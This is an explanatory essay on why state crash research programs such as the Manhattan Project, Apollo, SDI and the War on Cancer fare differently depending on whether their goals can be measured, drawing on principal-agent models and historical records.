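# How crash research programs behave when their goals cannot be measured

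## Crash programs and measurable goals

A crash program is a state research effort given unusual money and priority in order to obtain a technology quickly. The expression comes from the American military. Late in 1940 the Army Signal Corps Laboratories built eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside the normal procurement channels, and the word soon spread to other hurried work. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Governments have also run crash programs to conquer cancer, to shield a country from nuclear missiles and to build machines that reason. For these programs it was hard, and sometimes impossible, to say what would count as finishing.

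Crash programs spend more money to finish sooner. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) lists three ways to do this. A government can put more people on the job, with diminishing returns. It can overlap steps, starting one before the last has yielded all its information. Or it can fund several rival approaches at once, so that at least one works out early.

Scherer explains the logic of rival approaches with an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. One prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flying it shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected wait is 58 months. With two, the chance that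 at least one is good rises to 64%, and the expected cost and wait fall to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third prototype shortens the expected wait again but raises the expected cost. Nelson found it still worth buying if a month's delay costs the air force $1 million.

The whole gain from extra prototypes depends on the test flights. If the air force could not learn from the flights which design was good, it would have to choose blindly, and every extra prototype would add $10 million and save no time. So the typical method of a crash program, backing several approaches and dropping the weak ones, works only where managers have some way to tell which ones are weak.

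### Four things that make a goal measurable

People tend to call a goal "clear" or "vague" as though that were a single property. There are at least four separate things involved, and a program can have some of them without the others:

- an agreed endpoint, meaning a state of the world that funders, researchers and critics would all accept as showing that the program has succeeded;
- a test of the endpoint, which somebody can actually carry out;
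- valid intermediate tests, meaning cheap checks during the work that reliably predict whether the program will reach its endpoint;
- an independent judge, whose money, job and reputation do not depend on the program.

Everyone might agree, for example, that a perfect missile shield would stop a full-scale attack, but nobody could stage such an attack to test it. Cancer research has nearly the opposite problem, because statisticians count the deaths every year but no one has settled which number would count as victory.

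Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson argued in *Nature* that research solves social problems best under three conditions, one of which is that people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, they compared childhood vaccination with the teaching of reading. Vaccines work everywhere and researchers largely agree about them, whereas the best way to teach reading varies with the setting and decades of study have produced no consensus.

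### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, which was to build a nuclear device that explodes. Its scientists did so on July 16, 1945, when they set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* points out that after Trinity everybody on the project knew it had worked. The paper contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, because researchers do not agree on how they would recognize it.

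The project also had good intermediate tests. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which was necessary for making plutonium in quantity. Later, chemists could weigh the plutonium and measure how far the plants had enriched the uranium. A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, so each measurement helped managers judge how much work remained.

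Most of the money went into making that material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion:

| Site | What it did | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | enriched uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | made plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | designed the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
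| Everything else | raw materials, other research, overhead, heavy water | $237 million | 13% |

The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes from these figures, in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), that the project was arguably more a work of industrial production than of scientific research. Nearly three-quarters of the spending went on plant rather than running costs. That matters for any comparison with cancer or AI, because a government can inspect what factories turn out but has to rely much more on what researchers tell it when it pays mainly for research.

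Other parts of the project were far from clear, and nobody knew which method of making the material would work. In May 1942 American officials were backing five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they carried four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favorites in December 1941, but officials canceled its production plant less than a year later. The builders also put up heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. The project pursued several options at once, as in Nelson's fighter example but on a much larger scale, and this worked because the engineers could measure what each method produced.

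The bomb's purpose was also unclear because it changed during the project, and the clear endpoint for the device gave no guidance on what to do with it. According to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), the work began out of fear that Germany was building a bomb, and the American weapon was to be a deterrent. As the money and effort piled up, officials came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. A group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion about this, but the people in power never took their proposals seriously.

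The Manhattan Project also had little independent oversight. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for President Roosevelt, told the president that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy. Early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Bush had guessed the project would cost $400 million, and it cost about $2 billion. The lack of an auditor hardly mattered for judging whether the bomb worked, since an explosion is difficult to fake, but it mattered much more for judging whether the project was worth its cost or should continue once the German threat had gone.

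### Apollo

Apollo came closer to having all four. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes its goal of landing American astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely as "clear and singular." NASA could work toward this in steps, first flying the spacecraft without a crew, then sending a crew around the Moon, then rehearsing everything except the landing. Congress approved the money publicly. Millions watched on television when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and the Soviet Union had reason to expose a failure.

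As with the bomb, choosing a method took time. President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, and NASA took more than a year to decide that a small lander should separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit. The work was also dangerous despite the clear goal, and a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967.

Even Apollo, the model case of a crash program with a measurable goal, had some goals that could not be measured. Besides the landing, its official goals included establishing technology for other national interests in space, achieving American "preeminence in space", exploring the Moon scientifically, and developing the ability to work there. Preeminence, for example, is hard to test. The landing was so vivid that people judged the whole program by it, and few asked whether the other goals had been met.

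### Wellerstein's objection

Politicians and commentators often ask for "a new Manhattan Project", and Wellerstein has collected such calls for solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, among much else. In 2024 a US congressional commission asked for a similar program to acquire AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). Wellerstein objects in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012) that these people misunderstand what they are asking for. The original was a gamble at long odds. It took resources from other wartime needs, it had essentially no outside audit, and after a certain point nobody at the top could raise the question of stopping it. It looks like a sound method now because it happened to succeed. Wellerstein thinks Apollo is a more realistic model for a democracy, and would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat comparable to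 a Nazi atomic bomb.

This is a serious objection to copying the project's institutions, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a testable endpoint helps. Secrecy and a captive budget would have protected a failing bomb project as well as a successful one, at least for a while. But neither could supply a successful explosion, and the people in charge knew they would eventually have to produce one.

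### Goodhart's law

Programs that cannot test whether they have reached their goal still have to report something every year, usually a substitute they can count, such as patents or scientific papers. These substitutes are subject to Goodhart's law, which in its general form holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975.

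A number such as papers published may track good research fairly well before anyone is rewarded for raising it, because good research produces papers. Once salaries or budgets depend on the number, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may involve little good research even if nobody cheats.

A valid intermediate test is hard to game because someone later in the process depends on the real result. Suppose the Army had rewarded Oak Ridge by the pound of uranium shipped, regardless of quality. The plant could have met its target with poorly enriched uranium, but Los Alamos would have discovered this as soon as its chemists analyzed a delivery. A cancer program may have no such check for twenty years.

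### Other crash programs compared

The table compares these two programs with six others. Costs are approximate and not adjusted for inflation. The entries under the four conditions are judgments, and some are arguable.

| Program | Dates | Rough cost | Goal | Agreed endpoint | Test of it | Valid intermediate tests | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1942–46 | $2 billion | an atomic bomb | yes | yes | yes | no |
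| Apollo (US) | 1960–73 | $19 billion | a crew on the Moon and safely back | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft (US) | 1946–61 | $1 billion | a bomber that flies on a reactor | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| War on Cancer (US) | from 1971 | over $100 billion | the "conquest" of cancer | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Strategic Defense Initiative (US) | 1983–93 | $30 billion | a defense that makes nuclear missiles obsolete | no | no | partly | partly |
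| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | $400 million | computers that reason and understand language | no | no | no | no |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–23 | €600 million | a computer simulation of the human brain | no | no | no | partly |
| Genesis Mission (US) | from 2025 | over $5 billion announced | double the productivity of US science in ten years | partly | no | not yet | not yet |

The most useful check on the argument is the nuclear-powered aircraft program, which shows that a measurable goal does not guarantee success. Its goal, an aircraft that could fly on reactor power, was about as easy to test as Apollo's, but the program ended after fifteen years without achieving it. A measurable goal may still make failure easier to see.

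Genesis is unusual because its goal contains a number. The Department of Energy (2025) announced that the mission would use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. But there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026), one session at a summit with universities was meant to gather views on how to evaluate it. By July 2026 the administration had already selected 278 projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that Genesis has 26 priority areas, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal. It asked for fewer areas and for measures that could show whether the mission is succeeding.

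### How far to trust the comparison

Eight programs is a small sample, and six of them are American. The sample leaves out the large state programs to build bombs and rockets in the Soviet Union and China, which ran under quite different politics.

Hindsight is a worse problem. These programs are famous because of how they turned out, and anyone who knows that a program disappointed is likely to find its goals vague. If the Trinity test had failed, historians might now write that the Manhattan Project's leaders could not choose among five methods and lost track of which enemy the bomb was for.

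The programs differ in many ways besides their goals. The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb and Apollo with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which had several, sometimes conflicting goals and is generally regarded as less successful. Over 35 years the energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo's $98 billion or the Manhattan Project's $22 billion. But in its peak year it took only about 0.5% of federal spending, against 2.2% for Apollo and 1% for the bomb. Weak commitment may have hurt it as much as muddled aims. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, stress instead that the government was practically the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so it could decide for itself what was good enough, whereas energy technology has to win over millions of buyers who already own something that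 works.

The maturity of the science is another factor. Martin and Halina observe that the Manhattan Project began with about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics behind it. Another of Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions is that research should improve an existing technical core. A goal may be easy to test because scientists already understand the field. In that case, some of the apparent benefit of measurable goals comes from starting after the science has matured, and eight cases are too few to separate the two effects.

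In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reasonably concluded that such comparisons can supply concepts, warn of approaches that failed and widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Eight programs are too few to predict how often something will happen, but they can help identify mechanisms, which one can then look for in programs with clear goals as well. Some of the mechanisms do appear there. The cost of the Manhattan Project rose fivefold and its leaders could not bring themselves to question it, so vague goals cannot be the whole explanation when a cancer program or a missile shield overruns its budget and proves hard to stop.

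## How governments commit to goals that cannot be tested

Governments usually end up with untestable goals while trying to do something else, such as inspire the public (the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI), keep up with a rival (the Soviet space shuttle) or get a bill through a legislature (the American War on Cancer).

### An aim announced before anyone had specified it

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan gave a televised speech on national security. About 80 percent of it was unrelated to missile defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), but near the end he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He and his staff had worked on the text for about 72 hours, "right down to deadline", according to his *Diary Entry* (1983) from that day.

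Reagan's (1983) *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* combined several aims. It called for making nuclear weapons obsolete, which would mean stopping bombers and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles. A few sentences later, the "ultimate goal" was only to remove the threat from strategic missiles. That night he ordered an effort to "define" a research program. In the directive that followed, the White House's *Eliminating the Threat from Ballistic Missiles*, he asked for a study of the roles missile defense could play in American strategy. So officials began working out what missile defense was for after the president had promised it.

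Others defined the program's goal in their own ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) describes critics who took Reagan to mean an impenetrable shield, and supporters who thought any defense was better than none. The Pentagon office that ran the program wanted enough defense to make Soviet planners doubt that a first strike would succeed. An undated briefing paper in the Reagan Library's digitized folder *U.S. Policy Statements on SDI* (2025) gives the aim as stopping a militarily significant share of Soviet missiles, "probably more than 50%". By the program's own estimates of the Soviet arsenal, a defense that stopped half would have let several thousand warheads through.

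Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, doubted that the government could reconcile SDI with deep cuts in nuclear arms. In a personal note he dictated in February 1985, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he observed that both were articles of faith with Reagan and that the job of reconciling them had gone to committees "simply unable to confront basic questions of this nature."

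### The Nitze criteria

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz, came up with something closer to a test. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, he gave three conditions for a missile defense, which *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, lists as follows:

- effectiveness, meaning that the defense works;
- survivability, meaning that it can withstand an attack on itself;
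- cost-effectiveness at the margin, meaning that extending the defense costs less than the extra weapons needed to defeat it.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $5 million, while the United States has to spend $10 million to stop it. Moscow can then keep ahead of any shield at half the cost, which gives it a strong reason to build more warheads. If the costs are reversed, building more warheads is a poor use of money, and arms cuts start to look attractive.

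Reagan made survivability and cost-effectiveness official conditions for SDI that May in a directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House, 1985). These conditions addressed common fears that a fragile defense would tempt an enemy to strike it first in a crisis and that an expensive one would set off a race in offensive missiles. Congress later wrote both into law.

The criteria probably could not have served as an endpoint on their own. They were conditions for buying a defense, and a modest system could have met them without making missiles obsolete. A cheap, sturdy defense of American missile silos might have met all three while leaving every city exposed, and Reagan's directive ruled out that kind of defense as the program's goal. No public number defined "effective," and the cost test depended on Soviet prices and on countermeasures that nobody had yet seen. Nitze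 had used the same cost test in the missile defense debate of the late 1960s, when analysts compared the price of an interceptor with the price of a missile. That comparison failed once planners realized that an attacker could destroy the defense's radars.

But the criteria had one great advantage over "impotent and obsolete": a particular design could fail them. They might have made a reasonable intermediate test. Later events suggest that several people in the government understood this well.

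Fred Ikle, the undersecretary of defense for policy, complained in 1986 that the country might wait some 12 years for any return on SDI, and that Congress would lose patience. Ikle (1986) called SDI's criteria "unjustifiably difficult" in *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, because no other weapon had to withstand every countermeasure the Soviets might conceivably invent. This is a fair point about other weapons, but SDI, unlike them, was supposed to make an enemy's arsenal obsolete.

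That December Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger proposed to deploy the shield in phases. His department drafted a directive with a new criterion, whether a deployment was "part of the entire system". Almost any hardware could have met it, since nobody had settled what the entire system was. In *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*, the two White House aides advised against the change, largely on political grounds, because the old criteria had protected the program from the charge that it was destabilizing. They did think Weinberger had a point about cost, since comparing one interceptor with one warhead handles the large fixed costs of a first deployment badly. They had brokered a compromise to describe cost-effectiveness as more than an economic idea and to delete specific cost comparisons from policy guidance, which kept the name of the test but removed the part that anyone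 could calculate.

In January 1987 the program's director, General James Abrahamson, told Nitze that the first phase would not be very effective, cost-effective or survivable (Nitze 1987, *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*). He said the second phase might stop 70% of Soviet warheads and come close to meeting those criteria, and a third, in 1997 or later, should meet them fully.

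In a paper printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, told Reagan that phasing gave "an explanation why we should not ask the first system" to make missiles obsolete. They also argued that the first phase could count as cost-effective if its satellites were reasonably hard to attack, because it would create uncertainty that extra Soviet warheads could not easily remove. Cost-effectiveness had been a ratio of two costs, but it now depended on a judgment about how uncertain Soviet planners would be. A few days after the meeting, Nitze told Reagan in *Letter From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that research had not yet shown that any system could meet the criteria.

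The Pentagon moved the first phase into its demonstration stage in September 1987. The military chiefs had written secret requirements for it, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the available technology had largely determined those requirements. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that President George H. W. Bush changed the mission in 1991 to protection against limited strikes. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, so no one found out whether a shield could pass Nitze's tests against its arsenal.

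Some of SDI's supporters believed that Nitze had meant his criteria to kill the program. General William Burns, who had worked with him, replied that the criteria were a formula for killing only "an early, imprudent deployment". No such deployment took place, but the criteria were not the only reason. The military chiefs thought they knew too little to decide, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses was also an obstacle.

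### A rival's project becomes the goal

The Soviet government approved its own space shuttle in February 1976, while the American one was still under construction. Soviet analysts had been trying to work out what the American shuttle was for. NASA was forecasting as many as 60 flights a year, each carrying up to 29.5 tonnes of cargo into orbit and up to 14.5 tonnes back. Specialists at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow could not find enough civilian cargo to fill it, and they estimated that it would not be cheaper than ordinary rockets. They inferred that it must have a hidden military purpose. They thought it might carry laser weapons into orbit for testing and bring them home, or dive over Moscow and drop a bomb.

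NASA needed the Air Force's support to get the shuttle approved, so it accepted the Air Force's demands for a large cargo bay. It also justified the cost with flight forecasts that it never came near meeting. The American shuttles made nine flights in their busiest year, 1985.

Soviet planners decided to match the American space shuttle's abilities so that they could do whatever the Americans turned out to be doing with it. The result, Buran, was very similar in shape and size. It flew once, without a crew, on November 15, 1988, circling the Earth twice and landing itself on a runway. Buran succeeded as an answer to the shuttle, but hardly any cargo needed it. The money ran out as the Soviet Union collapsed, and the program ended in 1993.

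Buran does not fit neatly into a simple division between clear and vague goals. Its engineers had exact specifications and could test whether they had met them, but nobody could test whether meeting them would benefit the country, because the specifications came from the United States and Soviet planners had guessed wrongly at the American reasons for them.

Rivalry also helped keep SDI going. Reagan's 1985 directive called the program a prudent hedge against a sudden Soviet deployment of missile defenses. Such a hedge has no natural end point, since it remains useful as long as the rival might deploy them.

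Competition does not always lead to untestable goals, though. The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany but had a clear endpoint. Apollo is an even better example, because President Kennedy was looking for a contest with a clear endpoint. In April 1961 he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether there was a space program that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win, and he settled on landing on the Moon.

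### A phrase that holds a coalition together

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The philanthropist Mary Lasker drove the campaign. The next year Congress passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday, and a panel of advisers to the Senate proposed an independent cancer agency that would report to the president, much as NASA did.

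Many groups could support "the conquest of cancer" because they meant different things by it. Lasker and her allies wanted cures soon and thought scientists were too slow to turn what they knew into treatments. Virus researchers wanted to find the viruses they suspected of causing human cancers. Cancer hospitals wanted new centers. Nixon wanted credit for the program and particularly did not want the credit to go to Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in 1972. Kennedy took his name off the bill so a Republican could sponsor it.

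University scientists and medical schools were the hardest to win over. They wanted money for basic biology and feared that a separate agency would break up the National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of their work. Some also doubted that the science was ready. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

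The bargaining in 1971 was mostly about who would control the money. Under the final compromise, the National Cancer Institute stayed inside the National Institutes of Health, but the president would appoint its director and receive its budget directly. On December 23, 1971, Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. The act did not define conquest, and it dropped the 1976 date.

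Defining the goal would have forced the coalition to choose among its members' priorities. A goal of fewer cancer deaths would have given anti-smoking campaigns a strong claim on the money, while a target for patient survival would have favored new treatments. Basic scientists would have lost out under either. Congress likewise gave SDI four general goals in its 1988 spending law, including a hedge against Soviet efforts, leverage in arms talks and long-term research. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that defending against one accidental launch requires very different technology from defending against a determined attack, so someone would eventually have to set priorities.

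### The case for vague goals

The strategist Colin Gray defended SDI's open goal in a 1985 article kept in the Reagan Library folder. Critics said officials kept giving different reasons for the program. Gray answered that SDI was an exploration of what new defenses might achieve, so nobody could tie it to one military purpose "at this time". He saw no contradiction in hoping for a complete defense one day and a modest, useful one sooner.

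Cancer research offers the best support for the argument that a vague goal can allow for unexpected discoveries. In 1976, the year once set for conquering cancer, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal bird gene. This did much to establish that cancers can arise from damage to a cell's own genes. The drafters of the 1971 National Cancer Act could not have set this discovery as a milestone, and a law that committed the money to finding human cancer viruses might have left less room for it.

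Precise goals can also commit a program to the wrong target, as Buran's specifications did. SDI narrowly avoided this. Its 1987 plan grouped the space-based interceptors inside orbiting "garages", which Pentagon reviewers worried would be expensive and easy to attack. According to GAO, the program began to study an alternative called Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that could each operate alone. An independent review endorsed it in 1990. If the government had committed itself to garages in 1987, it would have been buying a design that its own experts were about to replace.

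The reviewers' objections were about cost and survivability, which were Nitze's criteria. The engineers remained free to change the design, and they had a reason to do so because every design was held to the same demands. This suggests that a program can be vague about its means, and even its final form, if it is fairly strict about what would count against a proposal.

Gray's defense, published in the summer of 1985, was also limited by the words "at this time". By the end of 1986 Weinberger was asking Reagan to endorse phased deployment, with the first interceptors possibly in orbit by 1993, while his department tried to replace the criteria that the first phase could not meet. An open goal is much harder to defend once officials are requesting money to build rather than explore.

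## What theory predicts when only part of the work is measured

When managers cannot test whether a program is meeting its goal, they tend to reward whatever part of the work they can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled how a worker with several tasks responds when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is teaching. A school can test basic skills fairly well, but it has no good test of curiosity or creative thinking. Supporters of paying teachers by test scores expect them to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the tests leave out. In the model both sides can be right, because a bonus can raise total effort while shifting it toward the skills that are tested.

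### A worker with two tasks

Suppose an engineer in a crash program divides effort between output, which managers can measure, and safety, which they cannot. Call the two amounts a1 and a2. Effort has a cost to the engineer:

cost = ½(a1² + a2²) + ½a1a2

The last term makes the tasks compete, since the more the engineer does of one, the more tiring an extra unit of the other becomes. The engineer also cares about the work, and gets a satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either task. Managers then add a bonus b for each unit of output. The engineer keeps adding effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

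a1 + ½a2 = 1 + b

a2 + ½a1 = 1

Solving these gives a1 = ⅔(1 + 2b) and a2 = ⅔(1 − b). If each unit of either task is worth 1 to the program, the results are:

| Bonus | Output effort | Safety effort | Total effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

When managers introduce a bonus of 1, they see measured output triple, and total effort rises by half. But safety work stops and the entire net gain disappears, even though nobody cheats.

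The example slightly understates the case for bonuses, because the engineer already cares about each task exactly as much as it is worth. If each unit of output and of safety is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is 0.5, although it still cuts safety effort in half. If output is worth V1 per unit and safety V2, the best bonus is (V1 − 1) − ½(V2 − 1). With output still worth 2, it falls to zero when safety is worth 3, and becomes a fine of 0.5 per unit of output when safety is worth 4. So the right bonus depends largely on how much the unmeasured work is worth, and managers rarely have a number for that.

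The effect of the bonus also depends on how much the tasks compete. If the last term in the cost had a minus sign, work on one task would make the other easier, and the same bonus would raise safety effort from 2 to 2.67. Some engineering works this way. For example, firing a rocket engine on a test stand shows both how powerful it is and how it might blow up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a harsher result for a worker who can move attention freely between tasks. Their example is a contractor remodeling a house, where the owner can easily check whether the work finished on time but not whether the contractor was careful or gave good advice. They assume that the job is worthless without care and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee. Any bonus for speed, however small, then draws all the attention away from care, so the best contract is a fixed payment. This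 would explain why deadline clauses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where a buyer can check the work against standards.

Governments have sometimes paid for crash work in a similar way. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so it had no profit to gain by skimping. Such a contract also gives a company little reason to save money.

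An employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer does better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the others to a worker with weaker incentives. A crash program could do this by setting up a separate safety office on fixed salaries. That should work for inspections, but during design, engineers make many of the choices that affect safety, and the program cannot hand those choices to another office. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same difficulty in factories, where a worker can always trade care for speed.

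### When the measure points the wrong way

A measure can also cover all the tasks and weight them badly. The economist George Baker studied this, and Holmstrom and Milgrom report his conclusion that bonuses should then be weaker than standard theory suggests. A simple version needs only some geometry. Suppose the sponsor wants f1a1 + f2a2, while the measure records g1a1 + g2a2. Draw the pairs (f1, f2) and (g1, g2) as two arrows from the same point, and call the angle between them θ. Let effort cost ½(a1² + a2²), and leave out any satisfaction in the work. The worker then chooses a1 = bg1 and a2 = bg2. The bonus determines how hard the person works, and the measure alone determines the direction. The bonus that yields the most value after costs is:

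b = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. When the arrows line up, cos θ is 1 and the bonus should be at full strength. At 45 degrees it should be about 71% as strong, and at 90 degrees there should be no bonus. The sponsor's potential gain shrinks faster, in proportion to cos² θ, so at 60 degrees it has fallen by three-quarters.

The formula also covers padding. Suppose a program can raise its test score either by making real progress or by choosing easier tests, which has no value. If easier tests raise the score as readily as progress does, the best bonus is half its full strength. If they raise it twice as readily, the best bonus and the sponsor's gain are each a fifth of their full size.

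The worker in Baker's model does nothing without a bonus, so even a poor measure is worth rewarding a little. The engineer in the earlier example was already doing useful safety work, so a small bonus did harm. The more a real program's staff care about its goal, the closer it is to the engineer's case.

To use the formula, a sponsor also has to know the direction of the goal. Apollo's managers knew it, but Reagan, the Pentagon office running SDI and the members of Congress who funded it had different goals in mind, so they could not have agreed on how far any particular measure diverged from the goal.

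### What managers can see

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted government agencies in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy* by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| Wilson's class | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | yes | yes | collecting taxes, paying pensions |
| Procedural | yes | no | an army in peacetime |
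| Craft | no | yes | an army at war, forest rangers |
| Coping | no | no | schools, police patrols, diplomacy |

An army changes class when a war starts because the war tests it. A crash program can contain several classes of work at once. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge were production work. Los Alamos was closer to craft, since the officers in charge could not follow the physicists' reasoning from day to day but would find out whether the bomb exploded. SDI officials could inspect contracts and watch flight tests but could not learn whether a shield would survive a real attack, so their program was mostly procedural. Basic research on cancer probably belongs with the coping agencies, at least over a few years.

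Wilson expected managers who cannot see results to fall back on rules. He wrote that outcomes are often uncertain and delayed, whereas procedures are "known, immediate, and defined by law or rule" (quoted in Lee 2006, *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*). Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion without assuming that managers are timid. An employer who cannot reward the main job can still encourage it by forbidding the alternatives, so some red tape is a sensible response to poor measurement. A program with an untestable goal is therefore likely to accumulate reviews, reports and restrictions, and staff can comply with all of them without getting closer to the goal.

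### When research can fix a problem

The three conditions that Sarewitz and Nelson published in 2008 concern the problem rather than the people working on it. There must be uncontroversial criteria for judging results, a technical core must already exist, and the technology itself must embody most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution, as ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains. A vaccine meets the last condition because it contains the important causes of its effect, so it works even in a badly run health system. Clear criteria also help people cooperate, because doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can all act on the same evidence without first agreeing about anything else. The models of pay leave out this benefit because they include measures only as a way to control a worker.

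On a strict reading, the Manhattan Project lacked a technical core, since it had a body of physics but no earlier bomb to improve. The conditions are therefore better treated as a guide to a program's odds than as requirements for success. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) recommend using them as a screening procedure within the wider process of choosing a technology. Sarewitz similarly advises that governments may still pay for research on problems that do not meet the conditions, but should describe it as exploration with a significant chance of failure and should not advertise quick results. Presidents and campaigners who need public support for a crash program will find this advice hard to accept.

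### Two vaccines

Vaccines also show that a clear goal and a good technical core may not be enough. The goal of an HIV vaccine is clear, since vaccinated people should catch the virus less often than others. Researchers had made many vaccines before, and the HIV effort was spending almost $1 billion a year. But Yaqub (2015) argues in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation* that the effort lacked the intermediate steps that made other vaccines possible.

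Polio researchers had such steps. Monkeys do not normally catch polio, but they become paralyzed if a researcher injects the virus into their brains. People do not catch the disease this way, but the paralysis gave researchers a clear result to guide their work on a vaccine. Yaqub and Nightingale (2012), in *Vaccine innovation, translational research and the management of knowledge accumulation*, describe how such models let scattered findings accumulate in stages, from simple, artificial laboratory conditions to the complexity of real use. An intermediate test can differ from the endpoint as long as it predicts it.

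The body does not clear HIV, so researchers had almost no natural recoveries to imitate. They also could not safely learn by trial and error in people, because a faulty vaccine could infect someone for life. The virus mutates so fast that six years after infection one person may carry as much variety as a worldwide influenza outbreak. Animals were little help, since HIV infects chimpanzees but does not give them AIDS. Researchers turned to a related monkey virus and built hybrids of the two, but laboratories used different strains and monkeys, so they often could not compare their results.

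A vaccine made from a protein on the surface of HIV went into large human trials in 1999 and failed completely. Researchers stopped another trial in 2007 after more people caught HIV in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. In 2009, a $119 million trial of about 16,000 people suggested a weak and temporary benefit. *Reappraising the Value of HIV-1 Vaccine Correlates of Protection Analyses* (Klasse and Moore, 2022) reports that a later vaccine of similar design did not protect people, and that some vaccines that had protected monkeys failed in humans. *A Zigzag but Upward Way to Develop an HIV-1 Vaccine* (2020) reports that no laboratory test of immune response could predict exactly which vaccines would work.

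As in Nelson's fighter example, researchers had plenty of candidates. But they had no equivalent of test flights to rule out the weak ones cheaply, so each serious candidate needed a large trial in people.

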